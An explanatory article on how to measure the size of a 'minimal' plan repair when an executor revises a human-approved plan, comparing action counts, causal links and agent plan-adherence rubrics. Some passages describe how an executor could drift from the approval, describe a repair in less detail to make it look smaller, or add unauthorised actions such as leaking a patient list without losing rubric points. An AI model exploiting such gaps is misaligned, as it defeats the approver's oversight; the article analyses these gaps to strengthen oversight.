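# Choosing the distance measure that defines a minimal plan repair

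## What a minimal plan repair is

Plan repair means revising a plan that no longer works as written. It is part of automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) say that a plan may need repair because the world turns out to differ from what the planner expected or because the goals change. They argue that it matters how little the plan changes during repair, a property they call plan stability.

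In many settings, a person (the approver) reads and authorises a plan before a system (the executor) carries it out. When something breaks, the executor could go back to the approver for every change, but this is slow and sometimes impossible. If the executor could instead make any change at all, the approval would mean little. One compromise is to let the executor repair the approved plan on its own as long as the change is minimal. Applying this rule requires a way to measure the size of a change.

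### Facts, actions and predictions

The usual formal picture of planning is sparse. A fact is a statement about the world that is true or false in a given state, such as "van 1 is at the depot". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the rule for computing what happens next, in the terms of STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s. If the preconditions hold in the present state, then

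next state = (present state − facts the action deletes) + facts the action adds

and if they do not hold, the next state is undefined. Whatever the action does not mention stays as it was. Planning researchers call this the frame assumption. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end; it puts no condition on the rest.

A small delivery will serve as the example throughout. A box of vaccine has to get from a depot, D, to a clinic, C, and the clinic needs notice of it. The goal therefore contains two facts, "box at C" and "clinic notified". At the start three vans stand at D, each in working order. The box is at D as well, and it is cold. Vans 1 and 2 are refrigerated and van 3 is not. The approved plan has four actions: load(box, van 1), drive(van 1), unload(box, van 1), notify. These are all the actions the example needs, with "v" standing for any of the vans:

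| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load(box, v) | box at D; v at D | box in v | box at D |
| drive(v) | v at D; v in working order | v at C | v at D; for van 3 also "box cold" |
| unload(box, v) | box in v; v at C | box at C | box in v |
| notify | box at C | clinic notified | nothing |
| fix(van 1) | van 1 at D | van 1 in working order; contractor holds a depot key | nothing |

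Refrigeration is not a fact of its own here. It appears only in what driving does: van 3 warms the box and the other two leave it cold. (Strictly, van 3 warms the box only with the box aboard, but in this example it never drives empty.)

Anyone can use the table and the initial facts to compute the states that the approved plan will pass through. Loading puts the box in van 1, driving moves van 1 to C, and unloading makes "box at C" true. Notify requires "box at C", so it has to come last. "Box cold" is true in the first state and nothing in the plan deletes it, so under the frame assumption it stays true to the end. No line of the plan mentions temperature, so an approver who was satisfied with van 1 because it is refrigerated was relying on a fact outside the text of the plan.

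Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that a plan is valid in the real world only if the model represents states and actions faithfully enough. If someone had wrongly entered van 3 as refrigerated, the computed final state would contain a cold box, but the clinic would receive a warm one.

### Three valid repairs

Van 1 breaks down before loading. The state no longer includes "van 1 in working order" but is otherwise unchanged. Such failures are typical. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a study of repair methods for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, traces them to preconditions that outside events or other agents have made false. The executor can find the failure before anyone lifts the box by simulating the approved plan from the new state. Loading succeeds in the simulation because load doesn't require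 a working van, but the simulation stops at drive(van 1), whose precondition is false.

A valid repair is a new plan that reaches the stated goal from the situation after the disruption. Three candidates are on the table:

- Repair A: fix(van 1), load(box, van 1), drive(van 1), unload(box, van 1), notify. An outside contractor fixes the van, which gives him a depot key, and then the old plan runs as written.
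- Repair B: load(box, van 2), drive(van 2), unload(box, van 2), notify.
- Repair C: load(box, van 3), drive(van 3), unload(box, van 3), notify. After the drive the box is no longer cold.

All three repairs are valid. In Repair A, the contractor restores the missing fact, and after that each precondition holds as it did in the approved plan. Repairs B and C do not need van 1. In all three, unloading precedes notify, and the last state contains "box at C" and "clinic notified". The warm box and the contractor's key do not affect the test, because the goal includes neither.

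The problem with the cold can fairly be blamed on a badly written goal. A real vaccine depot should include the cold requirement in its goal, and Repair C would then fail the test. Writing better goals works less well as a general remedy. Among the reasons Klassen, McIlraith and Muise give for incomplete goals are that people do not think of a side effect, do not know which facts the model contains, or expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense as another person would. Sometimes the model cannot represent the side effect, so nobody can put it in the goal even if they think of it.

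*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a difficulty that arises even when the goal is written carefully. In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two packages, and two plans of equal cost do so, but one leaves the truck where it started and the other leaves it somewhere else. With a single truck, one can add its starting position to the goal. In a larger task, nobody can tell in advance which initial facts can still hold at the end, and a goal that demands too many of them has no solution. Even in the vaccine delivery, a goal that required everything else to end as it began would rule out every plan, including the approved one, because some van has to end up at C.

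### Smallest by which measure

A distance measure gives a number, d(P, R), for how far a repaired plan R departs from the approved plan P. A repair R is minimal if it is valid and no other valid repair has a smaller distance from P.

Under this definition, a plan must be valid before its distance is considered. Without the validity requirement, the minimal repair would always be the approved plan itself, at distance zero, even though it relies on a van that does not start. Several valid plans can tie for the smallest distance. The minimal repair can also be drastic, if every valid repair is. An approver who permits "minimal changes" may well mean small ones, and that permission would not cover a drastic repair, even a minimal one.

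The definition doesn't specify d, and planning researchers ran into this gap early. Kambhampati and Hendler defined plan modification as solving a new problem "by minimally modifying" an old plan, by which they meant to "salvage as much of the old plan as possible". Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, quote this and remark that other authors are less explicit. They wanted to prove theorems about plan modification, so they had to define what counts as salvaged, and they gave three versions. Each counts the old steps that survive in the new plan. MODDEL allows deletions from the old plan, with new steps only before or after what remains. MODDELINS also allows new steps in the middle. MODMIX ignores order and counts the steps that the two plans have in common.

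The differences look technical until one tries them. Suppose the old plan is p, q, r, s, and suppose that two new plans would both solve the new problem. The number of old steps that survive is:

| New plan | MODDEL | MODDELINS | MODMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, p, x, r, s | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| p, q, r, y | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The second plan is the more conservative repair under MODDEL, the first is under MODMIX, and the two tie under MODDELINS. All three measures are fair readings of "salvage as much as possible", and all three depend only on the plans' steps. In an even shorter example from *Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009), a two-step plan and the same steps in reverse are identical if order does not count, and 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 if it does. Klassen and colleagues' definition of a change-minimising plan takes a distance function as an input and cannot be applied without one.

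The choice of distance measure also affects how hard it is to find a minimal repair. Nebel and Koehler proved that for some planning problems, a program can decide in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) whether any plan exists, but deciding whether some new plan keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete under MODDEL and MODDELINS. Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems. The result holds even if the old and new problems start from the same state and their goals differ in a single fact. Nebel and Koehler take this to confirm the intuition that a small change in the goal can force a drastic change in the plan. They could not find such a case for MODMIX.

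This weakens one of the two reasons they report for staying close to an old plan, that reuse should save planning effort. The other reason still holds. After a failure, one may want to respect earlier commitments, which are the conditions that other people or agents count on because of the plan. Repair is then fresh planning under constraints from the old plan. Nebel and Koehler accept the extra difficulty in that setting, where the aim is to keep as many steps as possible.

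Saetti and Scala (2022) write in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* that before their method, no planning system guaranteed a plan at the minimum distance from the one it received. Permitting an earlier system to make minimal repairs would in practice have meant permitting repairs that were fairly close to the original plan but not necessarily minimal.

### Distance from which plan

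The distance to the new plan can be measured from either the approved plan or the latest version of the plan. The latest version is convenient to compare with because the executor is running it when the next problem occurs.

When each repair is measured against the latest version of the plan, changes can accumulate over repeated disruptions. Suppose a plan has twenty actions and each repair may make at most two edits to the latest version. If the executor replaces two more of the original actions after each disruption, then after five disruptions every repair has obeyed the rule, but half the plan consists of actions the approver never saw.

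The triangle inequality makes the arithmetic exact. For any three plans P, Q and R it requires

d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R)

so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For a plain count of edits the reason is easy to see. One way to turn P into R is to turn P into Q first and then Q into R, and the shortest way cannot need more edits than that. Now let P₀ be the approved plan and P₁ to P₅ the versions after each repair. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

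d(P₀, P₅) ≤ d(P₀, P₁) + d(P₁, P₂) + … + d(P₄, P₅) ≤ 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10.

Five repairs of two edits each can move the plan at most ten edits from the approved version. The total is lower if a later repair undoes part of an earlier one, but the two-edit rule doesn't require this, and the total is exactly ten when the edits fall in different places. If the rule instead requires d(P₀, Pᵢ) ≤ 2 for every version, the plan stays within two edits of the approved version after any number of repairs.

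Comparing with the latest version also makes the minimal repair depend on earlier repairs. Suppose the executor has switched to van 2 and then, before anyone loads the box, van 1 starts after all. The repair closest to the latest version leaves the delivery with van 2, while the repair closest to the approved plan returns it to van 1, which is what the approver authorised.

Some measures called distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality. Patrón and Birch compare new plans with a fixed original, but they divide the number of missing and extra actions by the combined length of the two plans. They state that the resulting measure has the properties of a distance function, but a small example shows that it can violate the triangle inequality. The plans "a" and "a, b" differ by one action out of three, so they are 1/3 apart, as are "a, b" and "b". The plans "a" and "b" have no actions in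 common, so the distance between them is 2/2, or 1, which is more than the sum of the other two distances, 2/3. (Their full measure also has a term for differences between the final states. If all three plans end in the same state, that term is zero and the violation remains.) With a measure like this, the sum of the sizes of successive repairs is not even an upper limit on the drift. Plain counts of missing and extra actions do satisfy the inequality. A limit on the distance from the approved plan works with either kind of measure, because it applies to that distance directly.

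Research on side effects often uses a different reference point, the initial state of the world. Pozanco and colleagues count the facts that differ between the start and the end of a plan. In their truck example, the plan that leaves the truck elsewhere scores 6 and the one that brings it back scores 4. This measure makes sense for the situations they have in mind, where there is no earlier plan to stay close to. It works badly when someone has already approved a plan. Someone who authorised the vaccine delivery authorised the box leaving the depot and a van going to the clinic, but a count from the initial state would penalise both. Klassen and colleagues also quote a warning that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state will resist changes that come from other causes. They note that the warning applies less in classical planning, which assumes that only the agent changes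 the world. Plan repair cannot rely on that assumption, since it begins with an outside change, in this case a van breaking down.

A fixed reference also has drawbacks. Two successive versions that are each within two edits of the approved plan may differ from each other by four edits, so people who have adjusted to the latest version can face a larger change than the two-edit limit suggests. After enough disruptions, there may be no valid repair within the limit, and the executor then has to go back to the approver. The reference should change only if a person approves a new version, which then becomes the approved plan from which edits are counted.

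Fixing the reference does not determine the distance measure. Repair A keeps every line that the approver read but leaves an outsider with a key to the depot. The texts of repairs B and C differ only in the van number, but one of the repairs delivers warm vaccine. Which distance measure would rank A, B and C as the approver would?

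## Counting changed actions

The most direct way to measure a repair is action edit distance, the number of actions that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one plan into the other. Saetti and Scala use a common version and credit it to Fox and colleagues, who compared two ways of replacing a plan that no longer fits the situation: planning again from scratch, and adapting the old plan with a method built on the existing planner LPG. Adapting gave more stable plans and could also be faster.

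The main advantage of counting changed actions is that anyone with copies of both plans can do it, without working out what the approver cared about or predicting what will happen when the plan runs. Two people who disagree about whether Repair A is wise will still agree that it adds one action and removes none. If the executor claims to have made a single edit, an auditor can check that months later.

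The count may also roughly approximate the work of reviewing a change. Saetti and Scala argue that stability matters when people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan. A reviewer who knows a forty-step plan and receives a version with two new steps can start with those two. Programmers review code in much the same way, and Patrón and Birch base their measure on diff, the program that finds the lines two files have in common. But a reviewer can check at a glance that van 2 has replaced van 1 in three lines, while the single added line fix(van 1) requires asking who the contractor is and how he gets into the depot. Saetti and Scala's experiments measure how much plans change and how often planners succeed, but not how long reviewers take.

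### Versions of the count

Let P be the approved plan and R the repair, and treat each as a collection in which an action counts as often as it occurs. The version that Saetti and Scala take from Fox and colleagues is the symmetric difference:

D(P, R) = |P \ R| + |R \ P|

The first term counts the approved actions missing from the repair, and the second counts the actions the repair adds. Repair A keeps all four approved actions and adds one, so its distance is 0 + 1 = 1. Repair B keeps only notify. It drops three actions with van 1 and adds three with van 2, so its distance is 3 + 3 = 6. Repair C also has a distance of 6.

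The same distance equals |P| + |R| minus twice the number of shared actions. This form is easy to compare with Nebel and Koehler's MODMIX, which counts only the old steps that survive. Suppose a four-step plan has two possible repairs. The first keeps all four steps and adds ten, and the second keeps three and replaces the fourth. The first is better under MODMIX, with four surviving steps against three, but the second is better under the symmetric difference, with a distance of 2 against 10.

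A one-sided difference counts either missing actions or added actions, but not both. If only missing actions count, the executor can add any actions without increasing the distance. If only added actions count, it can likewise drop any step that the goal does not need, such as a temperature check that the approver insisted on.

Another choice is whether a swap counts once or twice. The symmetric difference counts it twice, as one removal and one addition. Counting it once gives Repair B a distance of 3 instead of 6. This choice can also reverse the ranking of two repairs. For example, a repair that swaps two actions is a larger change than one that adds three if each swap counts twice (4 against 3), but a smaller change if each swap counts once (2 against 3).

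Raw counts are hard to compare between long and short plans, which is the reason for a normalised form:

1 − |shared| / |union|

The union counts each action as many times as it occurs in the plan that has more of it. Repair A shares four of the five actions in the union, so its distance is 0.2. Repair B shares one of seven, so its distance is about 0.86. Dividing by the size of the union also preserves the triangle inequality, which dividing by the combined length of the plans can violate. For example, the distance from "a" to "b" is now 1, which equals the distance from "a" to "a, b" (1/2) plus the distance from "a, b" to "b" (1/2).

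Normalising makes additions count less than removals, because additions enlarge the union. Removing two actions from a four-step plan gives a distance of 2/4, or 0.5, while adding three gives 3/7, or about 0.43, despite the extra edit. Normalising also means that a fixed limit allows more edits to a longer plan. A limit of 0.1 would rule out Repair A's one added action but let the executor delete twenty steps from a plan of two hundred.

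None of these versions depends on the order of actions. Patrón and Birch object that when an action happens can drastically change the outcome, so they use the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that both plans contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In their example, the approved plan is A, B, C, D and the new one is Y, A, C, Z. The longest common subsequence is A, C. The new plan is missing B and D and adds Y and Z, so the difference is 4.

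| Count | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved actions missing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Actions added | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Symmetric difference | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Edits, with a swap counting once | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 − shared/union | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Missing plus extra, by longest common subsequence | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Order makes no difference to the three repairs, because the preconditions allow the approved actions in only one order. It would matter if notify had no precondition, because the executor could then notify the clinic before loading the box, while the box was still in the depot. The symmetric difference would be 0, since the actions are the same, but the sequence measure would give 2, for removing notify from the end and adding it at the start. However, the sequence measure counts every change of order, important or not, so it also gives 2 when someone loads two unrelated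 crates in the opposite order.

### Finding the repair with the fewest changes

A rule that permits only minimal repairs needs a way to find them. Saetti and Scala's method, RESA (short for "repair for stability"), turns the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem in which the cheapest plan is also the closest one. An existing planner then does the search. The construction works as follows:

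1. For each step of the approved plan, add a fact that means "this step is accounted for". The new goal consists of the original goal plus all of these facts.
2. Make a copy of each approved step that costs 0. It has the preconditions and effects of the original action, and it also marks its step as accounted for.
3. Give every action that does not occur in the approved plan a cost of 1.
4. Use counters to track how often the new plan has used each approved action. Once it has used an action as often as the approved plan does, any further use costs 1.
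5. Add a free action called "switch", which ends the real plan. After it, the planner can only "give up" approved steps that it has not used. Giving up a step marks it as accounted for and costs 1.

Each added action and each missing action therefore adds 1 to the planner's total, which equals D(P, R). In the delivery example, Repair A adds 1 for fix(van 1) and 0 for the four approved steps. Repair B adds 3 for the actions with van 2 and 0 for notify, then switches and adds 3 more for giving up the steps with van 1.

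If a planner finds the cheapest solution of the new problem, no valid repair can be closer to the approved plan than the one it contains. The copies keep the original preconditions and effects, so any solution contains a valid repair, and every valid repair corresponds to a solution whose cost equals the repair's distance from the approved plan. In the delivery, a cost of 0 would require exactly the approved actions, but van 1 cannot drive without a repair. The minimum cost is therefore 1, and Repair A is minimal.

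RESA does not use the original costs of the actions, so it would choose Repair A even if the contractor charged more than the price of a new van.

*Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) gives a small example of the same trade-off. An agent has made the first of seven planned moves towards a key when it meets a wall. One new route reaches the key in six moves but shares only the last with the old plan. It adds five moves and drops six, so its distance is 5 + 6 = 11. Another route takes eight moves, the first of them backwards, and rejoins the old route for the final four. It adds four moves and drops three, so its distance is 4 + 3 = 7, which makes it the minimal repair even though it is longer.

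Both totals include 1 for the move that the agent had already made. This does no harm in the grid, but it could in other plans. Suppose a plan begins with paying a supplier, and the disruption comes after the payment. If the executor compares repairs with the whole approved plan, a repair that doesn't repeat the payment counts as missing one action. Adding a second payment removes that difference, so the minimal repair would include paying the supplier twice. The executor should therefore compare repairs only with the part of the plan it has not yet carried out.

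Saetti and Scala tested RESA on 666 repair problems. They took tasks from the 2018 International Planning Competition, shifted the starting state by one, two or five random actions, and used the shortest plan from the competition as the plan to repair. On the 318 problems for planners that guarantee the cheapest plan, one standard search method solved 234 with RESA and 125 when it planned from scratch. With Delfi1, a winner of the competition, the order was reversed, at 229 against 243. RESA's plans were much closer to the old ones. In Spider, one of the competition's task families, Delfi1's repairs were on average about 12 actions from the old plan, against 36 for its fresh plans. (A planner that starts from scratch has no reason to stay close, so some gap was certain.)

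The guarantee does not hold for planners that accept any reasonably good plan. Lama, one such planner, usually produced plans closer to the old one with RESA than without it. But in the Termes tasks, where plans are very long, its repairs differed from the old plan by 1,160 actions on average, compared with 605 for plans made from scratch.

The construction produces a problem that is only proportionally larger than the old one, but the planner still has to search it, and that can be hard. Saetti and Scala cite Nebel and Koehler for the general result that plan reuse is PSPACE-complete, as ordinary planning is, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. So although anyone can quickly confirm that a repair makes two edits, confirming that no valid repair makes fewer may take an exhaustive search.

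### Counting decisions instead of actions

An approver would probably describe Repair B as one change, using van 2 instead of van 1. It scores 6 because three actions name the van and each swap counts twice. Counting decisions instead of actions would bring the score closer to 1.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, count this way for travel itineraries. They divide an itinerary into slots, each standing for a meaningful commitment: the flight on a given route, the hotel or car in a given city, the city for a given day, or the set of attractions for a given day. They report the number of edits to these commitments and the share of the original slots whose content is unchanged.

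Their test starts from itineraries that a traveller has accepted and makes a flight, a hotel or an attraction unavailable. Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 had a valid repair. The researchers compared three systems. The first replanned the whole trip, using a language model to extract the requirements and a constraint solver to build the itinerary. The second was a hierarchical repair algorithm, and the third was a language model that edited the itinerary locally. Full replanning averaged about 6.6 edits and preserved 65% of the slots, while the other two averaged about one edit and preserved about 92%.

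These averages cover only successful repairs, so each system's average comes from a somewhat different set of cases. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues compared the hierarchical algorithm with the best replanning system on the 346 cases that both solved. The gap remained, at 1.0 edits against 6.8.

The replanning system had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, while the hierarchical algorithm considered replacements only for the disrupted slots. The experiment therefore shows how much a planner changes when nothing rewards it for keeping existing bookings, not that replanning has to be disruptive. It also shows that small repairs were usually available. A valid repair has to drop the lost booking, so the minimum is one edit. The hierarchical algorithm averaged 1.000 edits and repaired 95.7% of the feasible cases, almost as many as the best replanning system (96.0%).

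Staying close to the original plan reduced success more when several disruptions happened at once. In 200 further cases with two or three disruptions each, the best replanning system succeeded 93% of the time, the hierarchical algorithm 89%, and the local editor between 67% and 75.5%, depending on the language model.

These edit counts depend on how the study divides a plan into slots. Because the study identifies a flight by its route, a replacement that leaves ten minutes later counts the same as one that lands at midnight. Moving a museum visit from Tuesday to Wednesday counts as two edits because it changes both days, while moving the traveller to a hotel across town counts as one. Someone who chose the hotel because it has a lift would consider the hotel change the bigger of the two. The study's two measures also treat attractions differently. Three attractions on one day form a single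 slot for the preservation rate, but replacing all three counts as three edits.

These are sensible choices for a benchmark, and any other slots would have required choices too. But deciding what counts as one slot also means deciding what matters to the traveller. For the vaccine delivery, natural slots would be the vehicle, the destination and the notice to the clinic. Repairs B and C would then count as one edit each, and Repair A would count as none, because no slot records who holds a key to the depot.

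### Scoring agents against their plans

Evaluations of language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses the actions) often need to score how closely an agent followed a plan. This is nearly the same as measuring a plan repair, except that the original plan is compared with a record of the agent's actions instead of a repaired plan.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, have a language model read the record and rate plan adherence from 0 to 3. They instruct it to treat every omitted or incomplete step as a failure, regardless of the effect on the final result. Reordering or replacing steps without explanation also lowers the rating. Superfluous actions count mainly toward a separate efficiency rating. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, use a similar rubric with an explicit rule that extra actions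 and retries carry no penalty unless they replace a planned step or prevent its completion.

Both ratings follow |P \ R|, the missing actions, and largely leave out |R \ P|, the added ones. This suits diagnosing agents, because an agent looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen has to open cupboards that no plan could list in advance. The same measure would be a poor limit on repairs. Repair A completes all four approved steps, so its contractor would not lower its rating. Under the rule of Oota and colleagues, the executor could also email the clinic's patient list to the contractor and still get full marks. A separate efficiency rating would not reliably catch this, because it penalises waste, and an unauthorised action can be quick and useful.

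If every skipped step is a failure regardless of its effect, then skipping a redundant second look at the van's papers counts as much as skipping a check of the box's temperature.

Both rubrics also update the reference plan when an agent replans. The judge then compares the agent's later actions with the revised plan, so the agent can drift far from the first plan without losing points. The highest rating from Jia and colleagues also allows deviations that the agent explains by unforeseen outside causes. A broken van is such a cause, so Repair C might earn a 3 if the executor explained it well.

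Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, do count additions. They studied programming agents whose instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Their compliance score combines three fractions:

- coverage = planned phases that occur / planned phases
- fidelity = planned phases / phases that are planned or occur
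- order = the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order / planned phases

The overall score is the cube root of their product. Coverage times fidelity equals the number of shared phases divided by the number in the union, so 1 minus coverage times fidelity equals the normalised distance from earlier, applied to phases instead of actions.

Suppose an agent finds the code, patches it and stops. Coverage is 2/4, fidelity is 1 and order is 2/4, which gives an overall score of about 0.63. The two skipped phases lower the score through both coverage and order. An agent that performs all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests loses points for fidelity, because the plan does not mention those tests. Liu and colleagues found that two of their four models often did this, and they consider the practice useful. A two-sided count registers additions, but it counts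 a helpful test and a leaked patient list equally, as one addition each.

These studies are also relevant to the claim that anyone can check the count. Besides the rating, Oota and colleagues used a program to test whether agents carried out all their declared steps in the declared order, with any other actions allowed in between. They asked two people to apply the same test to 100 records from simulated household tasks. The two agreed on 71 of them, for a kappa of 0.35 (kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

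Liu and colleagues had two people and a program assign 320 single actions to the four phases, and kappa was 0.99. That task was much easier because the categories were broad and the sample consisted of the first action in each phase. Still, the contrast is what one would expect, since formal actions such as drive(van 1) either match or do not, while plans in ordinary language require someone to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same step. Coarse descriptions make this decision easier but lose detail.

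### How the plan describes its actions

Even when actions are formally defined, the result depends on the vocabulary used to describe the plan. The table gives the symmetric difference for the same three repairs under four descriptions.

| Description | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each van by its own name | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| "A van", with names ignored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "A refrigerated van" or "an unrefrigerated van" | 1 | 0 | 6 |
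| Named vans, with one action for the whole transport and five for fixing the van | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Repair A is minimal when the plan names the vans. If names do not count, Repairs B and C have the same text as the approved plan, and A is the largest change. The last row keeps the names and changes only the level of detail. If loading, driving and unloading count as one action, Repair B replaces one action and scores 2. If fixing the van takes five actions, from calling the contractor to a test drive, Repair A scores 5. The vans and the contractor do the same things in every row, so the scores differ only because the descriptions do. This matters more if the executor writes the plan, because it can then make a repair look smaller by describing it in less detail.

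Only the description by refrigeration separates B from C. The others cannot, because swapping the names "van 2" and "van 3" throughout turns Repair B into Repair C but leaves the approved plan, which mentions neither van, unchanged. A measure that depends only on which names match must give the same result before and after the swap, so the two repairs are equally far from the approved plan, with or without normalisation and whether or not order counts.

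Saetti and Scala accept a limit of this kind. They recommend their distance when the presence or absence of an action is a good proxy for what the agent does, and write that other cases may need richer measures. There are several ways to add the missing information to a count.

One option is to choose better units, as in the third row. This ranks B and C sensibly if the approver was relying on refrigeration, but someone had to know that refrigeration matters. Grouping the vans by size or fuel would be just as easy, and could put van 3 in the same class as van 1. Another option is to give drive(van 3) a higher weight than drive(van 2). RESA allows this because its construction doesn't require action costs to be 1, and the lowest-cost plan would then have the smallest weighted distance. With either method, the count depends on a model of the approver, which is built into the units or weights.

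A less demanding remedy uses earlier approvals. Saetti and Scala (2025) extend the method to a set of validated plans and measure each repair by its distance from the nearest one. Suppose the approver authorised the same delivery with van 2 last week. Repair B is then at distance 0, Repair A at 1 and Repair C at 6, and nobody has to explain what makes van 2 acceptable. However, the distance doesn't reflect what has changed since the approval. If van 2's cooling unit has failed in the meantime, Repair B still scores 0 because the text of the plan is the same.

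## Keeping the reasons behind each step

Repair B replaces three of the four approved actions, but each new action serves the same purpose as the one it replaces. The box has to be in a vehicle before it can travel, and van 2 works as well as van 1. An action count doesn't reflect this because it leaves out what the actions are for. On another view, a repair is faithful to the approved plan if it keeps the reasons for the steps, even when the steps change. Measuring that requires a formal record of the reasons.

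### Causal links

The usual record is the causal link, which has three parts:

(producer, fact, consumer)

The producer is the last action to make the fact true before the consumer, which needs the fact as a precondition, and no action between them makes it false. Two imaginary steps complete the picture. "Start" produces every fact in the initial state, and "goal" consumes every fact that the goal requires. The approved delivery then has nine links:

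| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| start | box at D | load(box, van 1) |
| start | van 1 at D | load(box, van 1) |
| start | van 1 at D | drive(van 1) |
| start | van 1 in working order | drive(van 1) |
| load(box, van 1) | box in van 1 | unload(box, van 1) |
| drive(van 1) | van 1 at C | unload(box, van 1) |
| unload(box, van 1) | box at C | notify |
| unload(box, van 1) | box at C | goal |
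| notify | clinic notified | goal |

Following a step's links to the goal shows why the step is in the plan. Van 1 drives to C so that someone can unload the box there, and someone has to unload it there because the goal and the notice both require the box to be at C.

Let L(P) be the set of links in the approved plan and L(R) the set in the repair. The causal-link distance is

1 − |L(P) ∩ L(R)| / |L(P) ∪ L(R)|

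which is the normalised action distance with links in place of actions.

Repair A keeps eight of the nine links. It loses the link from start to drive(van 1) because the van is no longer in working order at the start. A new link from fix(van 1) to drive(van 1) replaces it. The contractor also needs van 1 to be at D, which adds another link. Repair A shares 8 of the 11 links found in either plan, for a distance of 0.27. If the contractor could fix the van anywhere, the extra link would disappear, and Repair A would share 8 of 10, for a distance of 0.2. Repairs B and C each share only 1 of 17 links, the one from notify to the goal.

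| Causal-link distance | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each van by its own name | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Van names ignored | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

With named vans, this measure gives Repair B an even larger distance than the action count did (0.94 against 0.86). A link includes the actions at both ends, so changing the van also breaks the links from unload(box, van 1) to notify and to the goal, although notify hasn't changed. If names are ignored, Repair B has exactly the same links as the approved plan, and the ranking reverses. To let steps change while keeping the reasons behind them, the measure therefore needs a rule for deciding when a new step plays the same role as an old one.

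Ignoring names is a crude rule, and it leaves Repairs B and C tied. No action needs "box cold" or the contractor's key, so neither appears in any link.

### When an action is justified

Causal links can also show that a step has no reason to be there. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, aim to remove useless actions from plans, for example when someone wants to reuse a two-goal plan for only one of its goals. They define several standards for judging whether an action is justified.

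Backward justification is the weakest condition. An action is backward justified if it establishes a fact for the goal or for another backward-justified action. Some useless actions meet this condition. Suppose someone wants a cup of hot water, pours hot water from a kettle and then puts the cup in a microwave. Microwaving is the last action that makes the water hot, so it counts as justified even though the water was already hot.

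Well-justification is stricter, because it requires that the plan fail without the action. It rules out the microwave but can still miss useless groups of actions. In Fink and Yang's example, someone fills a cup, empties it, fills it again and heats it. Removing only the emptying makes the second filling impossible, because the cup is already full. Removing only the second filling leaves the cup empty when it goes into the microwave. Both actions are therefore well-justified, even though the plan would still work if both were removed.

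A plan is perfectly justified if it would no longer reach the goal after removing any group of its actions. Finding such a version of a given plan is NP-hard, so Fink and Yang offer a faster test called greedy justification. It removes one action, then every action that has become impossible, and checks whether the rest still reaches the goal. This test detects the unnecessary actions in the example of the emptied cup.

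Repair A is perfectly justified because the van cannot drive without fix(van 1) and every other action is needed too. The contractor therefore passes all of these standards, but some steps that an approver might insist on would fail them. Suppose the approved plan had included a temperature check that makes the fact "temperature checked" true. If no later action needs that fact and the goal doesn't mention it, the check fails even the weakest test. Similarly, a plan that notifies the clinic by phone and by email has one notice too many to be well-justified, but the approver may have wanted both in case one failed.

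### How PRIAR repairs a plan

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992) built a repair method on causal links in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*. Their system, PRIAR, works with a hierarchical planner, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only actions remain. PRIAR keeps the resulting tree of tasks and the causal links, which Kambhampati and Hendler call validations. The validations form the plan's validation structure, an explanation of why the plan is correct.

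PRIAR then annotates each task in the tree with three sets of links:

- links that leave the task, because something outside needs a fact produced inside (e-conditions)
- links that enter the task, because something inside needs a fact produced outside (e-preconditions)
- links that pass over the task, because a fact has to stay true while the task runs (p-conditions)

Suppose the planner treats load, drive and unload as parts of one task, "transport the box". Four links enter this task from the start, and two stay inside it. Two more leave it, one to notify and one to the goal, both for the condition "box at C". No link passes over transport, but the link from unload to the goal passes over notify, so whoever notifies the clinic must not move the box.

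When the situation or the goal changes, PRIAR marks the facts that no longer hold and any added or dropped goals. It then checks the links for three kinds of fault. A link is missing if a goal or precondition has nothing to support it, as when the clinic also asks for a signed receipt. A link is failing if its fact no longer holds when the consumer needs it, as happens to "van 1 in working order". A link is unnecessary if it no longer leads to any goal.

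When a link is unnecessary, PRIAR removes it and then any task that no longer has links leaving it. That can make further links unnecessary, so PRIAR works backwards through the plan, removing those too. If the clinic no longer wanted notice, PRIAR would delete notify but keep unload, because the goal still requires the box at C.

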